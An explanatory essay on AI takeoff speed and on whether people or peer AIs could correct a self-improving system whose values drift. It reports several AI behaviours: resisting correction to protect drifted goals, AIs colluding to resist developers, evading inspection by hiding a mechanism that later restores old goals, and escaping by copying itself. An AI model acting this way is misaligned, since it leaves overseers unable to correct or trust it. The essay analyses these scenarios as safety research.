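# AI takeoff speed and the correction of a self-improving system whose values drift

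## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems of roughly human ability to systems far more capable than people. Researchers have disagreed since at least the 2000s about how long it would take. The length matters because a shorter takeoff leaves people less time to notice and correct a system whose aims go wrong partway through.

Other AI systems might correct a system whose values drift. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) presents this idea and its main weakness. Goertzel and Pitt were working on OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. They doubted that anyone could guarantee that such a system would act for people's benefit, so they looked for ways to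 improve the odds. One was to build a society of AGIs instead of a single AGI. If the members have roughly equal power and roughly similar ethics, and one starts to go "off the rails", the others are in a position to correct its behaviour.

Goertzel and Pitt concede that such a society "is no protection against a single member undergoing a 'hard takeoff'", in which its intelligence rises sharply while its ethical principles shift. That member soon has far more power than the others and different aims, and the others can no longer defend the values they share. But Goertzel and Pitt suggest that a largely uniform community might mount an "immune response" to the outlier. They say that whether it could do so in time depends on takeoff speed.

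They credit the idea of mutual correction to *Creating a Cooperative Future*, a 2009 talk that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave to the Bay Area Artificial Intelligence Group. In his slides he compares AIs with other groups that have to keep their members in line. Multicellular organisms have immune systems to fight cancer, and human societies have police and courts to deal with criminals. For a world of humans and AIs, he wants social contracts that the participants enforce themselves and that hold up against malicious members, collusion, deception and "accidental runaway". He asks for entities that monitor one another, groups that do the enforcing, and a limit on any individual's power.

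The limit on individual power matters most here. A police force is not much use against someone stronger than the whole force, and an AI in hard takeoff has exceeded that limit. So Goertzel and Pitt describe what happens when one of Omohundro's conditions fails. Omohundro saw the difficulty too, and on one slide he asks whether two entities of different power can coexist.

### Self-improvement, drift and correction

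Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build more capable AI, which in turn helps build the next. Each step from a system to its successor is a generation. Goertzel and Pitt described a fairly pure case, in which an AGI that understands its own source code rewrites it, becomes more intelligent, and so gets better at rewriting it. The AGI might also take over more hardware, or design new hardware and move onto it. They were cautious about how far this could go, because nobody had experimented with such a process and it might run into bottlenecks. They thought comparisons with nuclear chain reactions were more poetic than scientific.

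The loop also includes a more ordinary case, in which people use one system to help design the next and stay involved throughout. The difference matters for correction because somebody can in principle inspect a separate successor before running it, but may have no such chance with a system that rewrites itself as it runs.

Value drift is a change in what a system pursues, or in the principles it acts on, that its makers did not intend. The definition includes intent because some makers want a system's values to develop. Stephan Vladimir Bugaj and Ben Goertzel, for instance, argue in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* that any learning system soon moves away from its initial state. They expected a rapidly evolving intelligence to reason its way out of ethical rules that were too rigid or too simple, and they preferred to teach it ethics through long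 experience with people. Drift also differs from starting with the wrong values, although the two may look the same from outside.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) examines the case that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. It uses "correction" for cases in which a system starts seeking power in unintended ways, people notice, and they prevent it from getting that power. Correction can be easy, as when a lab sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

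The argument about drift needs a slightly wider sense that includes repair: noticing that a system has gone wrong, then stopping, restraining or repairing it. Restraining a system does not necessarily repair it. In Carlsmith's example, a system that its trainers penalise for lying may learn not to lie, or it may learn not to tell lies that they would detect. Similarly, a society of AIs could restrain a wayward member without changing its values.

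Drift is a departure from what the makers intended, but a community of peer AIs (other AI systems of roughly similar capability that could act as correctors) would presumably correct its members towards the community's own ethics. The two standards agree only as long as the community itself has not drifted. It is also unclear what counts as a community. Goertzel and Pitt admit that one could describe a society of AGIs as a single AGI with many parts, though they think the distinction still means something when the members deal with people and other software as separate entities.

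### How quick is a hard takeoff?

Goertzel and Pitt do not define "hard takeoff" in that passage, but Bugaj and Goertzel define it as one of three scenarios. In a capped-intelligence scenario, hardware or software restrictions hold an AGI at a level comparable with humans. In a soft takeoff, the AGI may go well beyond that level, but slowly enough that people can keep interacting with it as it advances. The slow pace may be due to design or luck. In a hard takeoff, the AGI reaches some unknown threshold and then rapidly advances beyond what people can understand. They report guesses for how long this takes that range from a few milliseconds to weeks or months. People then cannot refine their ethical relations with the AGI step by step, and because nobody knows where the threshold lies, everything has to be in place at launch.

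In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) adopt the same three scenarios but extend the hard one to "a few years or less". They explain in a footnote that Bugaj and Goertzel had meant months or less, but that even a few years might be too little time for society to react properly.

The two pairs of writers seem to have different correctors in mind. Bugaj and Goertzel are writing about teachers who raise an AI through daily contact, and a teacher can do a good deal in a year. Sotala and Yampolskiy are surveying responses that include regulation and other action by whole societies, which can easily take longer. A takeoff of eighteen months would count as hard only under the longer definition. At the other extreme, Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the Slammer worm, malware that infected more than 90% of vulnerable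 machines within ten minutes, too quickly for a regulator or most engineers to respond. Whether a takeoff is hard therefore depends on the system's speed relative to that of whoever has to correct it, and any figure in months or years is a proxy for that comparison.

The definitions also differ in what they measure. Bugaj and Goertzel refer to a rapid increase in intelligence, while Sotala and Yampolskiy write of an AGI "taking effective control of the world". If hard takeoff includes control of the world, then peers cannot correct an AI in hard takeoff by definition, and we learn nothing about AI. Goertzel and Pitt's concession is more interesting because it claims that other AIs become powerless once intelligence accelerates, which could be false. It is better to use "hard takeoff" to mean only a takeoff too quick for people to adjust during it, so that the definition doesn't assume that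 other AIs are powerless.

A takeoff can also change speed partway through. Sotala and Yampolskiy imagine one that seems soft for its first ten years, giving everyone a false sense of security, until a hardware breakthrough turns it hard.

### What "fast" leaves open

People often use "fast takeoff" as shorthand for a whole story, in which one AI rewrites itself, leaps ahead of all expectations and ends up alone at the top. Carlsmith separates the parts. He defines takeoff as the escalation from some level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one, and then distinguishes five variants:

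- A fast takeoff proceeds very rapidly.
- A discontinuous takeoff proceeds much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted.
- A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor or group, possibly an AI system itself, with much more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else.
- An intelligence explosion is explosive growth, for some period at least, that comes from feedback loops in which AI drives further progress in AI.
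- Recursive self-improvement, in his narrower use of the phrase, is one particular system improving itself again and again.

He adds that feedback loops can also peter out, so anyone who expects an explosion owes a reason for it.

Takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. If the existing trend is already steep, AI will get from the lower level to the higher one in a short time just by staying on it. The LessWrong essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that the terms "slow" and "fast" lead people to confuse how smooth progress is with how long the wait will be, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead. In a smooth takeoff, AI contributes to AI development from early on, so the whole process might finish sooner. Both properties make correction harder, discontinuity by removing the warning and speed by removing the time to act on it.

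A fast takeoff does not require self-improvement either. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a "hardware overhang", in which computing power becomes abundant before anyone has written the software for AGI. Once the software exists, its owners could run thousands or millions of copies, possibly thinking much faster than people do. Carlsmith cites this as a fast takeoff without a feedback loop. Such a takeoff would be alarming for other reasons, but it fits the argument about drift poorly, because copying a system does not rewrite it and so gives its values no obvious reason to change.

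A takeoff can also be fast yet spread over many actors. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument by J. Storrs Hall that solitary self-improvement makes poor economic sense, because an AGI does better to specialize in what it is good at and trade for the rest. But a community of AGIs trading with one another could improve rapidly together and leave humans behind. They also cite the economist Robin Hanson, who suggests that AGI might make the economy double in months instead of years and sees this mainly as an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution. Both scenarios are fast, but in neither is a single AGI far ahead of the rest. People would still have little time to respond to an AI whose values drifted, but other AIs would be improving about as quickly as it was. Goertzel and Pitt's claim that the other AGIs are powerless therefore depends on capability being concentrated in one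 AGI, which speed alone does not ensure.

### The argument in five premises

With the terms separated, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system's values change while it improves itself, in ways its makers did not intend.
2. The improvement is fast.
3. One system pulls far ahead of all the others.
4. People respond too slowly to stop it.
5. Peer AIs cannot stop it, or will not.

If all five premises hold, a powerful system with drifted values goes uncorrected. Goertzel and Pitt's passage contains every premise except the one about people, which they leave out because they are discussing a society of AIs. Bugaj and Goertzel supply that premise in their account of hard takeoff, where the AGI learns too quickly for humans to interfere.

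Drift should depend on how many changes a system goes through and how much care goes into each, not directly on speed. A thousand careful rewrites should carry much the same risk whether they take a week or a century. Speed can still matter indirectly, because haste makes care less likely. Carlsmith points out that time spent making a system safe trades off against how quickly a developer can scale up its capabilities, and that competition can push developers towards risk.

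The premise that one system pulls far ahead depends partly on how fast capability grows. The lead and the doubling time together determine the size of the gap. The lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, and the doubling time is the time some chosen measure of capability takes to double. Suppose that leader and follower are on the same exponential curve, six months apart. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Without a lead, the two would be equally capable however fast capability grew.

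A factor of 64 may not be enough. The leader would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power to prevail over all opposition combined, not just over any single rival. Carlsmith similarly says that the success of a bid for power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the system's own capability.

The premise about people depends directly on how fast takeoff is relative to how fast people respond, so it can also be true because people are slow. Carlsmith thinks it is too optimistic to assume that a gradual takeoff would give enough warning to prompt an adequate response. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and some will press ahead for profit or competitive advantage even though they fully understand the risk.

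The premise about peers combines two claims. The first is that peers cannot stop the system, which depends on speed because it follows from the gap between them and the system. The second is that they will not stop it, which could be true at any speed. Peers might have the same fault because they share a design, training data or ancestry with the system, which is known as correlated failure. They might also collude with it or have no reason to intervene. Omohundro evidently worried about this, since his requirements include preventing certain kinds of collusion and punishing those who fail to punish.

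A slow takeoff would undercut Goertzel and Pitt's version of the claim, but it wouldn't show that correction works. Similar arguments would survive. The values might be wrong from the start, or they might drift in many systems at once, and then no single system needs to pull far ahead of the others. Carlsmith builds his own case for concern without assuming any of his five variants. He fears that nearly all people will lose power, whether to one AI system or to many. If basically all of the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways and driving most scientific and economic growth, he would consider the human position tenuous regardless of how the takeoff had gone.

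### Yudkowsky's two-year takeoff

Four years before Goertzel and Pitt, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out a version of the argument that involves no peers. His *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) lists his positions in a debate with Hanson, expressly without justifying them. He holds that an AI at some point becomes able to improve itself strongly and sustainably, and that its capability then surges to near the limits of its hardware. He calls this surge "FOOM". In what he regards as the default case, researchers with only shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, making changes that are net improvements but "may introduce value drift". Once the AI is intelligent enough to guarantee the results of its own modifications, its values freeze forever.

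Goertzel and Pitt cite another argument of Omohundro's, that advanced AI systems will very likely try to preserve their own goals, which seems to leave little room for drift. Both could be true if, as in Yudkowsky's sequence, an AI lacks the skill to keep its values stable early on and acquires it later. Drift would then happen while the system is still comparatively weak and stop by the time it is strong, leaving it permanently with whatever values it had by then.

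Yudkowsky expected a FOOM to be fast by human standards but did not insist that it would take only a week. He measures time in serial operations, the steps a processor carries out one after another. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10<sup>15</sup> of them in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, and he considers that whole range a narrow window. He thinks his argument would still hold if a FOOM took two years, or about 10<sup>17</sup> operations. Two years counts as a hard takeoff for Sotala and Yampolskiy, but not for Bugaj and Goertzel.

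Readers of the post focused on the two-year period. One commenter noted that if the AI became visible after the first year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Someone replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but has been done before. Others then argued over whether that was realistic. One asked how many people could be expected to stay quiet that long, and what would happen if an insider threatened to go public. Another pointed to Apple's secrecy and to the unpublished source code of Google and the hedge funds.

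The exchange shows that the two-year version needs an assumption that the one-week version doesn't. Either the project stays hidden for two years, or people see it and let it run. The second possibility is plausible because, as one commenter put it, an AI doing anything visible is probably doing something that at least some people want.

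## Why would a system's values change while it improves itself?

The argument's first premise is that a system's values change while it improves itself. The obvious objection is that a capable system would try to prevent this. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, or "drives", including one to improve themselves, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He had already asked, in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), whether such systems would still behave as intended after many generations. He answered that self-improvement pushes them all towards the same architecture, that of the rational agent in economics.

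### The case for stable goals

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot finds a more efficient algorithm, it will play better for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to rewrite itself. But a rewrite that subtly changed its goal would last just as long, and the result could be terrible by the standard of its present goal. A system that judges rewrites by its present goals should therefore reject any that would alter them. Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves in detail before each change, and to state their goals explicitly so that later versions would serve the same goals.

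Omohundro described three cases in which a system might change its own goals. First, the goal might refer to itself, as when the system's utility depends on the number stored as its utility function. Second, the goal might take up so much memory that the system deletes parts it doesn't expect to need. Third, in a case he credited to Carl Shulman, a system may gain by adopting a real desire for revenge and revealing it to its rivals, because they will then believe its threats. Omohundro called these cases odd, but the third may not be odd in a society of AIs that watch and punish one another. Similarly, a system under inspection might sincerely adopt acceptable goals, pass the inspection, and leave behind a mechanism that later restores the old ones.

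In an online discussion of Goertzel's views, one commenter went further, arguing that an AI with imprecise, drifting goals would at some point work out how to build an AI with precise, fixed ones. The first AI would build it because doing so would best serve its current goals, and the goals would never change after that. This is close to Yudkowsky's sequence of drift followed by a freeze. It isn't very reassuring, because a system that had already drifted would have the same reason to defend its new goals, including against people trying to correct it.

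Goertzel had a more basic doubt about whether goals are really independent of intelligence. He debated this with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, which studied AGI safety, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel found the separation useful in his own work, but he felt that a goal such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse is stupid in some sense that the usual definitions miss. Muehlhauser replied that it is stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. If Goertzel is right, a system's values might change simply because it becomes more intelligent, and perhaps for the better. But he offered his view as an intuition and admitted that he didn't have all the answers.

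### What a system needs in order to keep its goals

The case for stable goals assumes that the system has coherent goals, knows what they are, and has the skill to pass them on.

Omohundro's argument for coherence uses the expected utility theorem from economics. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A system that doesn't act as if it were maximizing such a function can waste resources. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles without ever being better off by its own standards. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to find and remove such faults in itself.

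But removing these inconsistencies changes the system's values. The circular traveller can break the circle by reversing any one of its three preferences, and its favourite city becomes Memphis, New York or Chicago depending on which one it reverses. Its original preferences don't determine which one that should be. Something similar may happen whenever a system has several goals and no fixed way to trade them off, like a robot that has to play both chess and checkers. So the process that Omohundro expected to end in stable values may begin by changing them, and the system's makers might not like the result.

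Goertzel doubted that such mathematics applies to real minds. He told Muehlhauser that the formal arguments that probability theory is the correct way to reason, some of which also rely on losing bets, rest on assumptions that a mind with limited computing power can't meet. Muehlhauser answered that finite minds can still approximate the ideal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, partly supports Goertzel. An agent can rule out every losing combination of bets only if it knows all the consequences of its beliefs, and no realistic agent does. Agents that fall short of the ideal "tend to get into wars with their future selves".

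A system's values may also change because it doesn't understand itself well enough. Omohundro accepted that when people first build a system, its goals may be hidden in a complicated algorithm. The system then has to work out what they are before it can protect them, and it may get them wrong. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that self-improving systems lack a faithful "functional self-model", an internal representation of how the system processes inputs, makes errors and responds to changes in itself. Access to its own code isn't enough, because the system can't deduce a change's later effects from the code.

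On this account, the lack of a self-model also limits self-improvement, because a system stops improving when it cannot predict its own behaviour well enough. This limit is not reassuring, because developers can also improve a system without understanding it. They can use trial and error, keeping whatever scores better, without anyone knowing what else has changed.

Even a system that knows its goals exactly may not know how to give them to a more capable successor. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that this is much the same problem people face when they build AI. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it, and the new AI starts to dismantle the hardware the first one runs on. Copying the original goal into the new AI doesn't necessarily help. If the goal counts only the paper clips each AI makes itself, the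 copy becomes a stronger competitor for the same resources. An AI that can't align its successor therefore has a good reason not to build it.

According to Salib, whether an AI's values drift depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. Drift occurs when the ability to improve comes first, which Bostrom called a "competence gap". An AI that recognises the danger but can't yet remove it should stop improving itself. Salib predicts that progress would therefore pause for a time at roughly human level, at least if the decision were left to AIs. He thinks the safer orders are much more likely, since roughly human intelligence seems more than enough to recognise the danger.

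This is a fair point about AIs that decide for themselves whether to improve, but at present developers usually make that decision, and a reluctant system would have to persuade or obstruct them. Salib argues that AIs could cooperate to resist improvement. But a system that resisted its developers to protect its goals would itself be a problem for correction.

### Trusting a successor that is more intelligent

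Even a system that has clear goals, knows them, and is as careful as it can be has to decide whether to approve a successor whose behaviour it can't fully predict. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem in a paper that *New report* (2015) summarises, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). They point out that a system able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as intelligent as the successor. A system therefore has to judge a more intelligent successor in more abstract terms, and they call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

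As a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes more confident that it will win but less able to guess its next move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to an agent that builds another agent, which has to approve the design without knowing exactly what its successor will observe, think or do. The analogy is imperfect because everyone agrees on what it means to win at chess, whereas the worry about a successor is that it may have a different goal from the agent that built it.

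Researchers have worked out the problem most fully for agents that rely on formal proof. In the tiling agents problem, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013, an agent tries to make sure it can trust its future selves to serve its goals. Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is acceptable, and it is considering a successor that reasons from the same axioms. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. But because the two share axioms, the agent would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

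Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that an agent with consistent axioms can't prove that everything it proves is true. If a sufficiently strong and consistent set of axioms proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it must also prove P. An agent that could prove this guarantee for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The agent may still be able to approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor faces the same obstacle, and each generation can prove less than the one before. Trusting future selves without any reason doesn't work either. *Embedded Agency* describes a "procrastination paradox", in which such an agent puts off a task forever because it can always do it later.

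*Embedded Agency* reports some positive results, but only for limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome instead of the best one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle. But an agent could trust its own reasoning without contradiction and still be wrong about what its successor will value.

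A real system would also probably not rely entirely on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares thought so too, but defended the approach as the best formal model available. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in its general setting, a system that accepts only updates with a proof of improvement must miss infinitely many real improvements. To improve faster than proofs allow, a system has to accept weaker evidence, and with it some risk of error at each step.

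A small risk of value drift in each change adds up over many changes. In an early debate about the Löbian obstacle, one participant considered a human mind that runs on a computer and makes a billion changes to itself. The participant expected it to end up with very different values, or to stop well short of a billion changes because ordinary reasoning couldn't give it enough confidence in each one. A rough calculation supports this. To keep 90% of its values through a billion changes, the mind could lose no more than about one part in ten billion with each change, assuming the losses compound.

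### Goals whose concepts change

A system can also keep the exact wording of its goals and still end up pursuing something else, because its concepts change as it learns. *Embedded Agency* discusses "ontological crises", in which the things an agent values turn out not to be part of a better model of the world. In a milder example from medicine, doctors used to treat the end of heartbeat and breathing as death, and many now also accept the loss of brain function. The instruction "keep patients alive" therefore covers different cases, although nobody has rewritten it. People argued about that change for years, but an AI that revised its concepts much faster might settle many such questions before anyone noticed them.

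This may matter less than it seems. A revolution in physics can leave people's values more or less intact, because those values concern everyday objects and other people, not atoms. *Embedded Agency* makes this point but leaves open what happens if the everyday concepts change radically. The goal-preservation argument doesn't help much here, since the system never considers a new goal that it could reject. It also isn't clear whether the result counts as drift, because the system's makers may have had no intention about the new cases.

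### When a test chooses the successor

Most of this theory concerns a system that chooses its own successor. At present, developers usually train the successor, often with help from the current model, and use tests to decide whether to adopt it. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether the tests measure what the developers care about, and little on any incentive the current model has to keep its goals.

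Moser and colleagues prove that no automated check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. This is a worst-case result about programs with no limit on their running time, and it doesn't apply to checks that consult a person.

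Another result in the paper seems more relevant to drift, because it needs no such trickery. It is a series of updates that each raise the tested score and lower the true one. Suppose there are ten tasks and the test has a time limit. The first system solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the test, so its true score is 10 and its tested score is 0. Its successor solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all, so its true score is 9 and its tested score is 1. Each later update makes the system fast at one more task and unable to solve another. After five updates, both scores are 5.

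Repeating the same test would not reveal the loss to the developers, but running one with a long enough time limit would. The example is about competence, but the same could happen to values. If a model's dishonesty appeared only in long conversations, for example, a test made up of short ones could favour a less honest successor every time. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly such losses could grow if whatever proposes the updates adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

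### Measuring drift across improvement cycles

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift directly. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, answer 189 questions and then revise each answer for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, they used an evaluation of the answer to write a prompt for the next attempt. They also compared every new answer with the first one and combined four kinds of difference into a "Goal Drift Index":

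GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

The semantic part of the index measures change in meaning, using the angle between numerical representations of the two answers. The distributional part compares the spread of recent answers with the baseline, the structural part covers format and length, and the lexical part covers vocabulary. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 using human judgements of a small set of answers. The process stopped early if the index crossed the threshold, if quality stopped improving, or if an answer broke all the rules set for it.

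| Type of task (63 each) | Initial quality | Final quality | Mean drift index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The index typically rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles. Truthfulness, the closest of the three to a value, improved least and accounted for all the violations, more than half of which were fabrications. This suggests that revision may reward fluency more than accuracy.

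But we can learn little from the experiment about values that change between generations. Sahoo and colleagues say each cycle produces an improved model, but their procedure changes the prompt without any retraining. The index compares answers, so replacing a wrong solution with a right one may also count as drift. The tasks are short questions with known answers, and none gives the model a goal to pursue over time.

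It is also unclear how much the safeguards contributed, because Sahoo and colleagues did not test a system without them. They assume that such a system would drift more. They also give contradictory figures for the share of tasks that settled down within the 20 cycles, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. They acknowledge that the index may miss values that were wrong from the beginning, since it measures distance from a starting point, and that human oversight may fail with very capable or deceptive systems.

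### Losing one per cent per generation

We don't know how much of a system's values would survive a typical generation, but a made-up figure shows how losses would compound. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of what matters in the previous one. About 90% is left after 10 generations, 61% after 50, and 37% after 100. The loss after ten generations is the same whether they take 40 months, at four months each, or ten weeks, at one week each.

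The example assumes that each generation independently loses the same proportion of what remains, but real losses may be correlated. A flaw in the training method could weaken the same value every time, so that honesty disappears while everything else survives. Unrelated errors might partly cancel out. Developers might also repair some of the damage. If each generation lost 1% and the developers then restored a tenth of everything missing, the total would settle at about 92% instead of falling towards zero.

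Losses could also be abrupt. A 1% chance of losing everything in each generation gives the same average loss as losing 1% every generation, but after ten generations about nine in ten lineages would be intact and the rest would have lost everything. The example also covers only one lineage, whereas competition could change the values of a whole population by favouring some lineages over others.

The percentage is also a bit misleading. *Embedded Agency* notes that optimization amplifies slight differences between a stated goal and what people want. A powerful system that keeps 90% of the right values could therefore do far more than 10% of the possible harm, especially if the missing values had restrained the others.

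Still, the example illustrates with numbers the earlier point that drift depends on the number of changes and the care taken over each, not directly on speed. If better checking reduced the loss from 1% to 0.1%, the system could go through 100 generations and still keep 90%. But suppose the better check takes three weeks. Developers with four-month generations could run it every time, and their system would keep 99% after ten generations. Developers with one-week generations would have to either wait for the check, giving up most of their speed, or skip it, leaving their system with 90%. If the check could run in a day, this disadvantage would mostly disappear. The faster check would still have to cover what the earlier tests missed, since in Moser and colleagues' example the problem gets worse with every update that passes the same test.

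## How fast could AI improve itself?

The time between generations depends partly on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. More capable AI can do more research, but improvements tend to get harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, progress keeps accelerating, and if the second is stronger, the boost from AI's help gradually fades.

### The feedback model

Davidson and Eth (2025), among others, have used a simple model to compare the two effects. The model covers only software improvements, meaning better algorithms and training methods on a fixed stock of chips. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, so each doubling of it takes more work than the last. Suppose AI supplies all the effort and does research twice as fast when its capability doubles.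 Each doubling of capability then takes 2<sup>(1/r − 1)</sup> times as long as the one before.

Each doubling of capability needs 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new research as the previous one, because cumulative research has to grow by that factor each time. But the AI also works twice as fast after each doubling, which halves the time a given amount of research takes. At r = 2, the second doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the first and takes 0.71 times as long. At r = 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long.

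If the first doubling takes four months, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4, 2.8, 2 | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4, 3.6, 3.2 | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4, 4.8, 5.7 | 8 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4, 8, 16 | 341 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as capable. At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 14 months. That is impossible, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to take effect first.

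Doublings get shorter when r is above 1 and longer when it is below 1, so people usually treat r = 1 as the dividing line. That line matters less for correction than one might expect, because even at r = 1, where each doubling takes the same four months, a thousandfold increase takes only 40 months. The length of the first doubling matters as much as r does. If it were one month instead of four, every time in the table would be a quarter as long.

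### What breaks the model

Researchers need chips to run the experiments that show which ideas work. If the number of chips stays fixed, AI that thinks twice as fast may not do research twice as fast. Suppose each doubling of capability speeds up research by only 41%. At r = 2, the second doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the first and the AI does it 1.41 times as fast, so it takes four months again, and growth is steady instead of explosive.

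Experiments can also be slow, however clever the researcher is. A large training run may take weeks, and nobody can be sure of the result until it ends. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month. At r = 2, the doublings shorten to a month by the fifth and stay there, so ten of them take about 16 months instead of 13. The limit removes the absurd result of infinitely many doublings in a finite time, but it gives anyone trying to correct the system only three more months.

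Tasks that still need people impose a different kind of limit. If people do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. If they do a hundredth, it can go at most a hundred times as fast. This limit rises as AI takes over more tasks, and it could disappear rather suddenly when AI takes over the last few.

The value of r may also change. It would fall if researchers found the easy improvements first, and it might rise after a conceptual breakthrough. Estimating r from past progress is hard because developers were adding chips and staff while improving their methods. Much of the recent evidence is therefore about the simpler question of how much AI already speeds up the people who build it.

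### Faster workers and faster research

Estimates of this speed-up range from almost nothing to a factor of 12. The lowest come from experiments by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. In early 2025, it found that open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment may be the ones AI helps most.

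The highest estimate comes from staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In informal polls, staff who used its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. It noted that people had put little effort into their answers and that a gain for one worker is not the same as a gain for the company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

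Output figures have a similar problem. In The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but more code isn't necessarily more progress. In a survey of how people use AI, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value. Workers may spend time on extra tasks that AI does quickly but nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

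Individuals can gain a lot from AI while their company gains much less. Suppose AI makes 55% of a company's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The company as a whole would work about twice as fast. Making the same 55% instantaneous would raise that only to about 2.2 times. To go much faster, the company would have to speed up the other 45%.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads." The measure tracks the share of work AI does rather than how fast research progresses, which may be limited by the work people still do. It recorded no research that AI had completed autonomously, so the feedback model's assumption that AI supplies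 all the effort does not yet hold.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees, and saw internal data on computing power, research methods and unreleased models. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score.

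METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

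Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

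The result also depends on a few models that nobody outside the company can test. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Anthropic's own estimate had been 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's was higher because it included newer models.

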